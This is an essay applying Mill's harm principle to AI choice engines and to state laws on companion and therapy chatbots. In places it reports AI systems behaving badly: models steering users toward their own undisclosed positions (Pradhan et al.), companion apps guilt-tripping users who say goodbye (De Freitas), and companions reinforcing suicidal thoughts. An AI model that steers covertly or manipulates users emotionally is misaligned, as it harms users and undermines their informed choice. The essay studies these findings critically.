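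Sunstein, who wrote *Nudge* (2008) with the economist Richard Thaler, now proposes a more personal method, the AI-powered "choice engine". *Brave new world?* (Sunstein, 2025) argues that choice engines could greatly increase human welfare if the law authorised or required them. A choice engine asks people about themselves and what they want, then recommends one or more options. On the insurance website, it might ask the woman which drugs she takes, whether she wants to keep her doctor, and how large a bill she could pay at once. It would then estimate her costs under each plan and show her the best three.

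Some engines would leave people freer than others. An engine that only lists suitable plans need not be paternalistic. Sunstein calls an engine moderately paternalistic if it puts real obstacles in the way of certain choices, such as repeated questions or extra clicks. A highly paternalistic engine would forbid every plan except the one it ranked highest, or make the others extremely hard to get.

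### Sunstein's case for choice engines

Ordinary nudges often affect the wrong people. Sunstein cites evidence that calorie labels have more effect on people with good self-control than on people without it, who may only end up feeling ashamed. Some households would pay to stop receiving reports on their energy use, although the reports save people money on average. In a study of graphic warnings on sugary drinks, the average participant would have paid about a dollar to avoid seeing them. A choice engine could help only the people who need it, in ways that suit them.

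Sunstein is especially concerned with "internalities", the costs that people impose on their future selves. A man may choose the health plan with the lowest monthly premium and overlook its high deductible, the amount he must pay himself before the insurer pays anything. If he breaks his leg months later, he will face a large bill he did not expect. A choice engine can show him this possible cost when he is choosing a plan.

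Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, argues that choice engines can be liberal because they help people overcome ignorance and bias while respecting their autonomy and dignity. Because people care about different things, he wants them to remain largely free to choose otherwise. He also warns that self-interested operators could use choice engines to exploit or deceive people, and he calls for legal safeguards.

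The philosopher Sarah Conly draws a stronger conclusion from people's mistakes. In the Jacobin interview *How Much Liberty Should We Limit?* (2026), she argues that society is justified more often than most of us think in restricting people's liberty to protect them from their own destructive choices. Sunstein's point that people differ is a good reply in the insurance case. A ban on high deductibles would protect the man who overlooked his but deprive a healthy woman with savings of a good deal.

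### Does an opt-out protect judgement?

Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that the greatest danger of choice engines is that they work. A woman who accepts an engine's advice about a car may get a better car than she would have found alone, but she has not weighed the options herself. Doing this once hardly matters, but if she does it for every important choice over ten years, she may no longer have the judgement to reject the advice sensibly, even though she is still free to reject it. The essay distinguishes agency, which is the ability to get what one wants, from autonomy, which is deciding for oneself what to want. A choice engine could increase her agency while reducing her autonomy.

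The essay also raises the question of who decides what counts as a mistake. Sunstein wants engines to help people choose as they would if they had adequate information and no biases. But a man who prefers a low premium now may be short-sighted, or he may need the money for his daughter's wedding this spring. If the engine classes his preference as a bias, it uses a standard that it set itself. Its recommendations may also shape his preferences over time, and if they do, his agreement with them won't show that they were right for him.

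The essay cites a study of high-school students by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) as evidence that dependence weakens people. Students who practised with ChatGPT scored 48% higher on the practice problems but 17% lower on a later exam without it. This is good evidence that people learn less when a machine does the work for them. It is weaker evidence about a choice engine, because students are in school to learn to solve problems, while few people want to become good at comparing insurance deductibles.

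The worry that people will lose their judgement is therefore serious when a system guides them through work, love and politics, but minor if it only helps with insurance. The objection about who sets the standard is stronger because it applies from the first use and equally to every subject, including insurance.

### Mill and Hayek

Sunstein (2026), in *Mill, Hayek, and Liberalism*, distinguishes Mill's argument that people know their own interests best from three others in *On Liberty*. Mill also held that individuality is part of well-being, that people develop their faculties by choosing, and that everyone can learn from other people's experiments in living. An AI system that predicted people's interests better than they do would undermine only the first argument, because the other three don't depend on people knowing best.

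The economist Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992) also defended freedom. He accepted that individuals are often ignorant and irrational, but he thought planners were in a worse position because they could never gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. Sunstein calls Mill a romantic about choosers and Hayek something like a romantic about markets and traditions that nobody designed. Evidence of human error is therefore a bigger problem for Mill's argument than for Hayek's. Hayek's is more vulnerable to AI, which might gather much of the knowledge he thought no planner could have.

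The Cosmos Institute answers that such knowledge does not exist until people act, live with the results and adjust. A family may learn which clinic answers the phone at night only when a child falls ill. A choice engine could collect that experience afterwards and pass it on, so Hayek's point does not rule out good advice. But if every family then went to the clinic the engine recommended, nobody would find out that another had improved. Mill's argument about experiments in living leads to the same worry. This supports Sunstein's view that Hayek's and Mill's defences of liberty are in important ways complementary, which he states in the abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Sunstein on Two Accounts of Freedom* (2026). Somin (2026), in *Reconciling Hayek and Mill's Divergent Defenses of Liberty*, also thinks they can be reconciled.

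### May people hand over their choices?

Sunstein has another answer to critics who want people to exercise their own judgement. *Second-order agency*, the Institute for Ethics in AI's announcement of a talk by Sunstein, points out that people who find a choice very burdensome may prefer to delegate it to a doctor, an employer or an AI system. Deciding who will decide is also an exercise of agency. A government that makes such people choose for themselves is also being paternalistic.

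Mill would have to agree that the state may not forbid a person to delegate her choices to a choice engine, since doing so harms nobody else. His exception for people who sell themselves into slavery does not apply, because she can switch off the engine, whereas a person who sells herself cannot undo the sale. The Cosmos Institute could reply that after enough years she will be unable to manage without the engine, but that is a reason to warn her rather than forbid her to use it.

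Sunstein's answer justifies letting a woman turn the engine on, but it is a much weaker justification for a government doing so on her behalf. If the state enrols everyone in AI-guided choice and most people never object, some of them have chosen to delegate the decision, while others haven't noticed that it is being made for them.

### Could AI ask questions instead?

Koralus, a philosopher at Oxford, sees two dangers when people face more choices than they can handle. A woman comparing forty insurance plans without help may give up or pick one at random. If a system steers her, she gets a plan, but somebody else has set the priorities. He proposes AI that asks questions, much as Socrates did, to help people examine what they think, and leaves the judgement to them.

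On the insurance website, such a system might ask how she would pay a $3,000 bill in March, and whether she would change doctors to save $40 a month. Her answers might show her that she fears one large bill more than a steady expense. This largely answers the objection about who sets the standard, because she sets it herself. Bastani's experiment offers some support for this approach. Another group of students used a version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers, and they largely avoided the loss on the exam.

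Questions can steer people too. A system that begins by asking about cancer will probably lead more people to buy expensive cover than one that begins by asking about their budget. Questions also take time, and people who came to the website for a recommendation may give careless answers. A sensible design would let users choose between questions and a recommendation.

Koralus also disputes Sunstein's argument that nudges are inevitable because every choice comes in some form that affects the result. He answers that people often choose the same way however officials present the options, and that a liberal government has to distinguish between what it does and what it merely allows. He suggests that calling every accidental influence "choice architecture" is like calling an unexplored part of the Amazon rainforest "garden architecture".

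He is right about the order of the plans. The website has to list them in some order, but it could list them by price or at random rather than to promote one. But Sunstein is right about people who do nothing, since the government must either enrol them in a plan or leave them uninsured. It may reasonably choose the plan likely to suit them best, as long as it tells them and lets them leave easily.

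### How do people use the power to intervene?

In experiments reported in *Knowledge and Freedom*, the economist Max Grossmann (2024) tested how people behave when they can overrule someone for that person's own good. Students played an official. Another participant, the chooser, had to pick between a guaranteed €15 and a lottery with an 80% chance of €20 and otherwise nothing. The official knew these odds and could either let the chooser decide or impose one of the options.

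In the first experiment, 300 officials made decisions for choosers who had seen no trial draws of the lottery, had seen up to 1,000, or knew the exact odds. The more the chooser knew, the less often officials intervened. In the second experiment, with 600 officials, 22% intervened when the chooser knew nothing about the odds, and about 8% did when the chooser knew them exactly. In both experiments, full information reduced intervention by more than 60%.

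When officials could decide whether to inform the chooser, about 80% did so, which suggests that people share much of Mill's respect for informed choice. But officials who imposed an option were about 30 percentage points less likely to give the information. Few withheld it as a deliberate strategy, so the gap may exist mostly because people who care less about another person's choice also care less about informing it.

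Mill would want an official who has to intervene to follow what the chooser would have wanted with full information. Grossmann told some officials what that was, and it influenced them about as much as their own preference did. He estimates that the official's own preference carried about a third of the weight. Officials also favoured caution. They imposed the certain €15 in 79.6% of cases when both they and the chooser preferred it, but imposed the lottery in only 52.2% of cases when both preferred the lottery.

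The officials were students deciding about small sums, whereas real officials answer to ministers, courts and voters. But real officials also have preferences, and they may be even more cautious than the students, because the public is more likely to blame them for a gamble that fails than for a safe choice that earns too little.

### Why information protects freedom

Grossmann sets out a simple model of the official's decision. The official gives each option *z* a score of

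*W*(*z*) = φ*U*(*z*) + (1 − φ)*V*(*z*).

Here *W*(*z*) is how good the official thinks it would be for the chooser to end up with option *z*. *U*(*z*) is 1 if the official prefers *z* and 0 otherwise. *V*(*z*) is 1 if the chooser would prefer *z* with full information and 0 otherwise. The number φ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the official gives her own preference. If she is unsure what the chooser would prefer, she averages over the possibilities.

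The following illustration takes φ = 1/3 from the experiments and invents the other numbers. An official prefers insurance plan *x* to plan *y*, and is 90% sure that a particular man would too if he understood both. If she imposes *x*, the expected score is

1/3 + 2/3 × 0.9 ≈ 0.93.

If she leaves him free and he is fully informed, there is a 90% chance that he picks *x*, which scores 1 because both of them prefer it. There is a 10% chance that he picks *y*, which scores 2/3 because only he prefers it. The expected score is

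0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2/3 ≈ 0.97.

That is more than 0.93, so she leaves him free. But suppose he misunderstands the plans and picks the wrong one four times in ten, whichever he would really prefer.

| He would prefer | He picks | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | *x* | 0.54 | 1 |
| *x* | *y* | 0.36 | 0 |
| *y* | *y* | 0.06 | 2/3 |
| *y* | *x* | 0.04 | 1/3 |

Multiplying each score by its probability and adding the results gives freedom a score of about 0.59. Imposing *x* still scores 0.93, so she overrules him. If she could explain the plans to him, freedom would again score 0.97 and she would have no reason to overrule him. This supports Mill's preference for warning people over restraining them.

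The model gives freedom little protection when people are poorly informed. With these numbers, the official would overrule the man if he made a mistake more than about 4% of the time. Even an official with no preference of her own (φ = 0) would overrule him if he made a mistake more than 10% of the time. If AI could predict what each person would want if fully informed, such an official would impose the prediction whenever the system was right more often than the person.

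The model produces this result because it counts freedom only as a way of getting people what they want. Mill also values choosing as part of a good life, which would raise the score for leaving the man free. For the model to favor leaving him free when he errs four times in ten, choosing would have to add 0.34, about a third of the whole scale. That seems too much for choosing an insurance plan, but not for choosing a career or a religion. A Millian who wants to protect both kinds of choice equally needs another reason, such as the danger of letting officials decide which of a person's choices matter.

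### Who is doing the steering?

A government adviser built on a language model could also introduce preferences that no official chose. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) put 220 questions with no correct answer to six language models. The questions ranged from whether governments should cancel student debt to whether it is acceptable to stand up as soon as a plane lands. They first made each model pick a side. Then, in new conversations, two users who leaned towards opposite sides each asked the model for help thinking the question through. By comparing the two replies, they could separate the influence of the user's view from that of the side the model had picked.

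When asked only to argue for one side, all six models argued either side well, and their own pick had almost no visible effect on the arguments. When users asked for help, the replies shifted towards the model's pick. Models criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of cases where it conflicted with their pick, but in only 16% of cases where it agreed. In 85% of the replies that criticised the user's position, the model disclosed no view of its own.

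The six models behaved very differently on questions of public policy. GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral 14B and Qwen3.8-27B mostly took the side the user leaned toward, while Grok 4.6 pushed its own view. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies. All six pushed their own views much harder on moral dilemmas. Since every model could argue either side when asked, Pradhan and colleagues attribute the differences to training. The models' developers therefore do much of the steering, whether or not they intend to.

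If a ministry bought one of these models for its insurance website, it would write the instructions, but the developer's training would still affect how the model treated a person who disagreed with it. A voter can hold the minister responsible for the instructions, but both may be unaware of the training.

The study used one English wording for each kind of request and other language models to score the replies, so the figures could differ in real conversations. It also did not measure whether users changed their minds, but Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment suggests that a chatbot's advice can affect decisions. A ministry could use Pradhan and colleagues' method to test a service before launch, by submitting pairs of invented applicants who differ only in which way they lean. The team wants models to disclose when their own position is shaping their advice, though it expects disclosure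 to make the influence visible rather than remove it.

### When does steering become compulsion?

A government insurance website that recommends a plan, explains why and shows all the other plans is giving advice, as Mill allows a friend to do. If people can decline the recommendation with one click and lose nothing by it, the state has not compelled anyone, even if nearly everyone accepts. The harm principle does not forbid such a service, though the government should still consider whether it gives people less practice in making choices.

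Steering becomes compulsion when the government places a burden on refusal in order to discourage it. Mill held that taxing alcohol solely to make it harder to get was a measure "differing only in degree" from banning it. The same applies to burdens of time and trouble. A single "Are you sure?" screen is a warning. If a woman who has understood the warning must then sit through ten more screens or book an appointment, the government is penalizing her choice. Some of Sunstein's moderately paternalistic engines would therefore count as compulsion, although every option remains available. So would a rule that sent people to the back of the queue for treatment because they had ignored the engine's advice.

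Mill does not allow deception either. To persuade someone is to offer reasons that they can examine and reject. A website that hid the cheaper plans, or invented a danger because an AI system predicted that it would frighten a particular man, would bypass his judgement. Mill includes fraud, along with force, among the methods that society may suppress, and the government cannot excuse deceiving the man by pointing out that he ended up with better insurance. The EU's ban on manipulative AI might not help him, since it applies only where significant harm results or is likely.

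Personalised advice is harder to classify, because a good doctor also explains the same risk differently to different patients. A reasonable test is whether the government would be willing to show people why they received a message. Mentioning the deductible because someone said they could not pay a large bill would pass, but writing to them at midnight because they are more easily frightened then would fail, even if everything in the message was true. Companies use such methods too, but people can usually change companies more easily than governments.

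## May the state keep adults from AI tools that endanger only the user?

Governments advise people about risky choices and also restrict products. Since 2025, many American states have begun to restrict chatbots, mainly companion chatbots such as Replika and the characters on Character.AI. Developers give these a lasting personality and a memory of earlier conversations so that users can treat them as friends or lovers. A few states also restrict therapy chatbots, which offer treatment for problems such as depression.

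Suppose a widower of sixty talks to an AI companion for three hours every evening, and his daughter believes it is ruining his life. Even if she is right, the harm is to him. The harm principle therefore seems to bar the state from stopping him, but Mill also wrote about dangerous goods and about people who make a living from other people's weaknesses.

### Dangerous goods and the people who sell them

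Mill argues that an officer should warn people about an unsafe bridge if he can, rather than stop them from crossing. Philosophers call this kind of rule soft paternalism, which allows interference only to make sure that a risky choice is informed and voluntary.

In chapter V of *On Liberty*, Mill applies the same idea to poison. He says the law may require a warning label, because the buyer "cannot wish not to know" what the bottle contains. But he rejects requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because that would make poison expensive, and sometimes impossible, to get for legitimate uses.

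Mill calls trade "a social act" because anyone who sells to the public affects other people. The state may therefore stop sellers from adulterating food or endangering their workers, and the only question is whether the rules do any good. But a rule meant to make a product hard or impossible to obtain infringes the buyer's liberty. Chatbot laws usually regulate companies, so a Millian has to ask how each law affects the widower.

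Mill was less sure about people who profit from promoting what society considers a vice. He thought the law must tolerate gambling, but he saw arguments on both sides about whether it must also tolerate the owner of a gambling house. One argument was that if an act is permissible, encouraging it should be too, and doing so for a living cannot make it a crime. The other was that the owner is not an impartial adviser, and people lose nothing if the state leaves them to decide for themselves, away from somebody who stimulates their inclinations for money. Mill saw "considerable force" in the second argument but would not say whether it justified punishing the owner while the gambler went free. He was firmer about alcohol. He held that the law may not ban its sale, because people also need sellers for legitimate use, but that the sellers' interest in drunkenness is "a real evil" that justifies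 restrictions on them.

Mill's refusal to enforce a contract of slavery also bears on AI companions. He reasons that a person's voluntary choice is evidence that he finds the result at least endurable. Staying in a job he could leave is further evidence, but a slave's staying is not, because he cannot leave. The widower can delete his companion, so the slavery exception does not cover him. But Mill says the reasons behind the exception apply much more widely, and that people should have some freedom to withdraw from almost any agreement that is not about money. The state therefore has a reason to make sure that users can leave.

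### What is known about harm to users?

Lawsuits and news reports have made a few deaths well known, mostly of minors. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a long romantic exchange with a Character.AI companion. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023 after using the same service extensively, according to Intelligibberish's *States Are Racing to Regulate AI Chatbots for Minors After Teen Suicides* (2026). The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death in 2025.

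Some cases involve adults. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) describes a Belgian father who died after an AI companion on the app Chai reinforced his suicidal thoughts. *The case for treating adults as adults*, by the free speech group FIRE, mentions a man who became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and later took his own life.

A lawsuit presents one side's allegations, and a death that follows months of conversation with a chatbot might have happened anyway. Fraser and colleagues accept that these cases do not prove a general causal link, but treat them as warnings of how serious harm could occur, for instance when a chatbot keeps agreeing with a delusion and never directs the user to a person who could help.

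OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, have conversations that show signs of suicidal planning or intent. This estimate does not measure how many people are in danger because of chatbots. About one in twenty American adults seriously considers suicide each year, and some of those who use chatbots will tell them about it.

The evidence from experiments with adults is more mixed. In 2025 Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a trial of Therabot, a chatbot they had built to provide therapy. They recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and gave about half of them access for four weeks while the others waited. Symptoms among users with depression fell by 51% on average, a much larger improvement than in the waiting group. But staff monitored the conversations, and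 the trial compared Therabot with no treatment rather than with a human therapist.

A trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, also from 2025, followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks. At the end, those who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants decided how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

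Trials of this size provide little evidence about suicide. By a standard statistical rule, if nobody dies in a trial of *n* people, the true risk of death could still be as high as about 3/*n*. For 1,000 people that is 3 in 1,000, roughly twenty times the annual American suicide rate. Only a study that followed a very large number of users and similar non-users could show whether companions raise or lower the suicide rate.

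Much less is known about minors, who rarely take part in such trials. Fraser and colleagues worry that prolonged use could keep adolescents from learning to form relationships. That is plausible, but nobody has followed a generation of users long enough to find out.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI's developer and Google in October 2024. The developer argued that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred her claims. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Orlando, let most of them proceed. She was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She allowed claims that the app was a defective product as long as they concerned its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, rather than the ideas it expressed. She also let the developer rely on its users' right to receive speech.

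The distinction between design and ideas resembles Mill's distinction between trade and opinion. It is harder to apply to a companion chatbot than to a car, because the chatbot's design consists largely of what it is likely to say. If developers train a companion to declare its love, a lawyer could call the declaration either a design feature or an expression of ideas.

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's lawsuit and several others, so no jury will decide whether the chatbot caused the boy's death. Intelligibberish reports that the terms are sealed. The ruling established only that such a claim can survive a motion to dismiss. Because it concerned a 14-year-old, it also gives little guidance on what a company owes an adult who understands what he is using.

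### The laws in December 2026

By late August 2026, 15 states had enacted 16 laws specifically about chatbots (Gluck and Fryc, 2026, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*). California added more on 10 September, including limits on children's chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The main types of chatbot law affect adult users in different ways.

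| Type of law | Example | What it means for an adult |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | New York | Reminders that the companion is not human |
| Crisis protocol | California | A referral to a helpline if messages suggest suicide |
| Age limit | The GUARD Act, a federal bill | Having to prove one's age |
| Therapy ban | Illinois | No access to therapy conducted by AI alone |

Congress has not enacted a comparable law. The GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026 (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026), but no full Senate vote had been reported by early December. The House passed a different package, the KIDS Act, in June. A Senate committee has since advanced four proposals of its own, and several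 senators have called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

### Disclosures and warnings

New York requires companies to remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human (WSHU (2025)). MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists Colorado, Georgia, Iowa and Rhode Island as having the same rule for all users. California, Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require the three-hour reminders only for minors, while Connecticut and Washington require reminders every hour for minors and every three hours for adults.

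These rules easily pass Mill's test because they compel the company but not the widower, who can read the reminder and carry on. But they may not do any good. A buyer may learn something from a label on poison, whereas Fraser and colleagues report that users typically know their companion is not a person and become attached to it anyway. A nightly reminder would only repeat what the widower already knows. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), by a think tank that opposes most restrictions on chatbots, predicts that people will click past such notices as they do past cookie banners.

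A more useful label would include facts the widower is less likely to know, such as whether the company tests which replies keep people talking, or who can read his conversations. This would also be closer to what Mill had in mind, because it would help him judge the product.

Warnings about health are more contentious. On 13 November 2026 NetChoice, which represents technology companies, sued New York over a law that makes websites display warnings written by the state (Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*). Experts disagree about how much screens harm the people who use them, whereas nobody disputes that arsenic is poisonous. Mill would let the state publish its opinion on screens freely, but his argument for labels does not extend to making a company present the state's side of a dispute as fact.

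### Crisis protocols

California's 2025 law, SB 243, requires companion platforms to have a procedure for detecting and responding to users who express suicidal thoughts (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026)). The platforms must refer these users to a crisis service and report the number of referrals each year. Most other states with companion laws have similar rules.

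A helpline number is advice, so it needs no special justification. Mill's remarks about the bridge could support more than advice, because his exception for people who cannot think properly would often cover someone in a suicidal crisis. About nine in ten people who survive a suicide attempt do not later die by suicide, which suggests that most had no settled wish to die. A companion that stopped its role play and urged the user to call somebody would act roughly as the officer does. The exception lasts only as long as the crisis, so it would not justify closing the person's account permanently.

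Mistakes do more harm as the response becomes more forceful. If the widower says that he wants to be with his wife again, he may be planning suicide or may simply miss her. An unnecessary helpline number irritates him for a moment, but an unnecessary police visit could frighten him and teach him not to mention his grief. The state should therefore require strong evidence of immediate danger before a company calls the police, but very little before the company offers a helpline number.

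### Age limits and the cost of proving one's age

Mill's principle does not protect children from paternalism, so a state may keep them away from AI companions if it has good reason to. But a company cannot turn away minors without finding out who is an adult. The GUARD Act would require companies to verify the ages of users of all chatbots, not only companions (Medill 2026). Barchart reports that users would have to open an account and show government identification or something comparable, and that companies would have to check again from time to time.

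Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, of whom 5% are minors. To exclude those 50,000 minors, the company also has to check the ages of 950,000 adults. Some have no government identification. Others would rather not connect their name to conversations about their marriage or health, and may stop using the chatbot. Records of who talks to a companion chatbot would also give the company, a hacker or a future government power over the people named in them.

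Mill accepted that buyers of poison should give their names, because this would deter murder. An adult who shows identification to use an AI tool threatens nobody, so the requirement can be justified only if the company may harm children by serving them and cannot turn them away without asking everyone for identification. As with poison, the state should look for the precaution that burdens honest people least.

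Software can reduce the burden by estimating age. OpenAI uses signals such as how long an account has existed and when its owner is active, and asks adults it mistakes for minors to take a selfie. If such a system misjudged 3% of the adults in the example, 28,500 of them would have to prove their age instead of all 950,000. ITIF cites a success rate of 99.3% for one company's software with 13- to 17-year-olds, but that figure does not measure how often the software would mistake a 22-year-old for a minor.

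ITIF prefers a "child flag", a setting that parents switch on when they give a child a phone and that apps would have to check. Adults would not have to do or reveal anything. Some parents would not switch it on, and some teenagers would borrow another phone, so it would protect fewer children than checking every user's age. Whether the extra protection justifies checking every adult depends on how dangerous the product is to minors. A check that confirms only age and keeps no record could be justified for an AI companion that offers sexual role play, but it is much harder to justify for every chatbot that people use to write letters or plan a holiday.

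American courts disagree about age checks for other websites. In 2025 the Supreme Court allowed them for pornography, and in June 2026 a federal appeals court upheld Ohio's restrictions on minors' use of social media. Mike Masnick of the blog Techdirt attributes the Ohio decision to moral panic. Also that June, a federal judge blocked a Nebraska law, ruling that its age checks would probably violate the rights of users as well as companies (MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026)).

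### Bans on AI therapy

In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but may not let it make treatment decisions or treat clients. Each violation can cost up to $10,000. Nevada passed a related law the same year (Future of Privacy Forum, *The Chatbot Moment*, 2026).

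Part of the Illinois law is easy to defend. A chatbot that claims to have a licence deceives its users, and Mill allowed the law to suppress fraud. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, alleging that one of its chatbots had presented itself as a licensed professional. But the Illinois law also stops companies from offering AI therapy to adults who know what they are getting. It makes the service unavailable, so it restricts buyers as well as sellers. Most people with depression are still competent to make decisions, and their choice of treatment seldom endangers anyone else. The ban therefore fails the third step of the test.

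Its defenders can say that patients cannot tell good treatment from bad, so their choice is uninformed. That is a soft paternalist argument, and it supports giving patients better information. Mill thought the state should examine candidates for the professions and certify those who passed, but should not bar anyone without a certificate from practising. He considered the power to exclude people too dangerous for a government to have. His view would let the state test therapy chatbots and publish the results, but leave adults free to use one that had failed.

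Few people today would go that far, since the same reasoning would let anyone practise surgery. But someone who accepts licences for human therapists still has a reason to object to the Illinois law, which gives a chatbot no way to qualify, however well it performs. Utah's 2025 law instead involves licensed therapists in developing mental health chatbots and calls for testing to ensure they are no riskier for users than therapy with a human. That rule would keep out dangerous products without banning good ones.

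The ban may also push people towards something worse. It covers services that companies offer as therapy, so an Illinois resident can still discuss his troubles with a general-purpose chatbot that nobody built or tested for that purpose. If a supervised product like Therabot works, the state has removed the better option.

### The case for adult choice

FIRE argues against making AI companies pay damages when adults suffer psychological harm from conversations they chose to have. It says companies would then have to remove anything that might upset their most vulnerable users, leaving every adult with a chatbot fit for someone "on suicide watch". Mill similarly objected that limiting the number of pubs treated workers as children and inconvenienced everyone because some people drank too much.

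FIRE also compares chatbots to songs and broadcasts, whose creators American courts have long refused to hold liable for listeners' reactions. The comparison is weaker for companion chatbots. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), a philosophical article whose title recalls Goethe's novel about a suicide, agrees that talking to a chatbot is a way of engaging with fiction. But it holds companies morally responsible for resulting harm, because they keep some control over a chatbot after releasing it and can monitor how people use it. Goethe could not see that a reader was in despair and change the next page. A company can do something like that, so it may owe that user more than a novelist owes a reader. It does not follow that the state may keep other adults from using the chatbot.

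Jennifer Huddleston, of the libertarian Cato Institute, stresses what users would lose. Chatbots describe the surroundings to people with impaired sight, help some autistic people work out how to handle an argument with a roommate, and are available at night, when therapists are not. She also cites 30 students who said that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. They were 3% of the roughly 1,000 surveyed, all of whom had chosen to keep using the app. Their reports are about as strong as the lawsuits as evidence, so a legislator who counts the deaths should also count these reports.

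Most of this defends choice by its results, so an opponent who expects different results can dispute it. Mill goes further. He would let the widower keep his AI companion even if it were bad for him on balance, provided the widower understood the risk and chose it freely.

### Conly's case for coercion

Sarah Conly rejects that last step. In her interview with Jacobin, she compares liberty to toothpaste, which is valuable only because it protects teeth. She thinks a freedom is worth having only if its good consequences outweigh its bad ones, and that losing any other freedom "is no loss". The freedom to vote passes her test, but she would ban cigarettes and restrict the size of restaurant portions and how much meat people eat.

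Mill and Conly disagree about which consequences count. If running one's own life is part of living well, as Mill thought, the widower loses something whenever the state overrules him, even if he ends up happier. Conly can reply that this loss must be small when the choice is between brands of cigarette or evening entertainments. She has a point about cigarettes, but choosing whom to confide in after a wife's death is much closer to the choices Mill cared about most.

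Even by Conly's standard, the evidence does not yet support banning AI companions for adults. Cigarettes harm nearly everyone who smokes them for long enough, and researchers have measured the harm for decades. Companions differ from one another, and the same one may comfort one user and isolate another. But if a large study showed that they seriously harmed most adults, her argument would justify a ban, while Mill would still only warn people. Her proposals also require officials who can be trusted to identify bad choices. She would prohibit spreading "dangerous falsehoods", and a government with that power could decide which criticisms of its policies were false.

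### Companies that profit from attachment

The company that owns the widower's companion may earn more the longer he talks. In 2025 Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School studied how six popular companion apps replied when users said goodbye. In about two in five of 1,200 farewells, the companion used a tactic such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something the user would miss. In experiments, such replies led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the effect.

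This is the kind of self-interested encouragement that made Mill hesitate over gambling houses. Several writers think his principle allows the state to restrict such encouragement. The economists Julian Le Grand and Bill New, and later Adam Oliver, defend rules against the nudges companies use to sell products that regulators consider harmful to the buyer. Oliver calls these rules "budges".

*Private acts, social acts and entrepreneurship* (2025), a paper from the University of East Anglia, accepts that Mill's position on comparable cases was broadly similar to theirs. But it argues that he could take that position only because his picture of markets was outdated. The economists of his time overlooked how entrepreneurs support individuality by offering people new things to want. The paper concludes that, once this is taken into account, rules against nudges that deceive nobody go against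 the spirit of the harm principle, even if a regulator thinks the product harmful.

The paper is persuasive about products such as a companion for widowers, which no official would have thought of inventing and which may offer some widowers a way of life that suits them. It is less persuasive about companions that use guilt to keep a user from leaving. A man who says goodnight has already told the company what he wants, and making him feel guilty so that he keeps talking adds nothing to the variety of lives open to him. The tactic is probably also deceptive, because a companion that says it will be lonely without him is making a false statement, though he may enjoy it as fiction, as he would a sad line in a play.

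A legislator can therefore restrict the tactics that keep people using a companion chatbot without restricting the chatbot itself. Colorado has banned chatbot points or rewards given at unpredictable intervals to keep people engaged. A similar rule could require a companion to let users go when they say goodbye, unless they have asked for a clingier character. Users would lose nothing they had chosen, so Mill's objection to keeping goods from the buyer would not apply.

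Fraser and colleagues propose a general duty of care in addition to rules about particular tactics, because they think the underlying problem is the power that companies gain over users' emotional lives. ITIF, writing about children, objects that such duties are so vague that companies would block helpful conversations about suicide or sexuality to avoid being sued. The same danger exists for adults, which is a good reason to start with specific rules whose effect on users legislators can foresee.

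### When is attachment no longer voluntary?

If the widower's attachment had taken away his ability to choose, soft paternalism would allow the state to do more than warn him. Strong feelings alone do not show that he has lost it. People rearrange their lives around a dog, a football club or a new lover, and nobody thinks the state should intervene. The number of hours does not show it either. Three hours a night may be too many, or a lonely man may sensibly prefer spending them this way to watching television.

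It matters more whether he wants to stop and cannot. Researchers could test this by building on the experiment in which people kept limits on their own screen time. They could offer companion users a nightly limit that is hard to override. If most users accepted and kept it, that would be good evidence that they had been talking for longer than they wanted to. If hardly any did, the claim that companions trap their users would look much weaker.

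Another test would be to pay a random group of users to give up their AI companions for a month, then measure how much they use them afterwards. Hunt Allcott and colleagues ran such an experiment with Facebook in 2018, and after four weeks away, people used it much less. A similar result would suggest that habit had kept companion users coming back. Unhappiness during the month would be harder to interpret, because people are also unhappy when they miss their friends.

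Researchers could also tell some users how a company tries to prolong conversations, then check whether those users change their behaviour. A user who learns about the tactics and still wants the companion has made an informed choice. If he is angry but carries on, he may have lost some control, although he may also find the companion worth the annoyance.

None of these results would show that every user had lost control, so they would not justify a ban. They would justify help for those who had, such as a limit that users cannot lift until the next day. Mill would not object to such a limit, because users would set it themselves.

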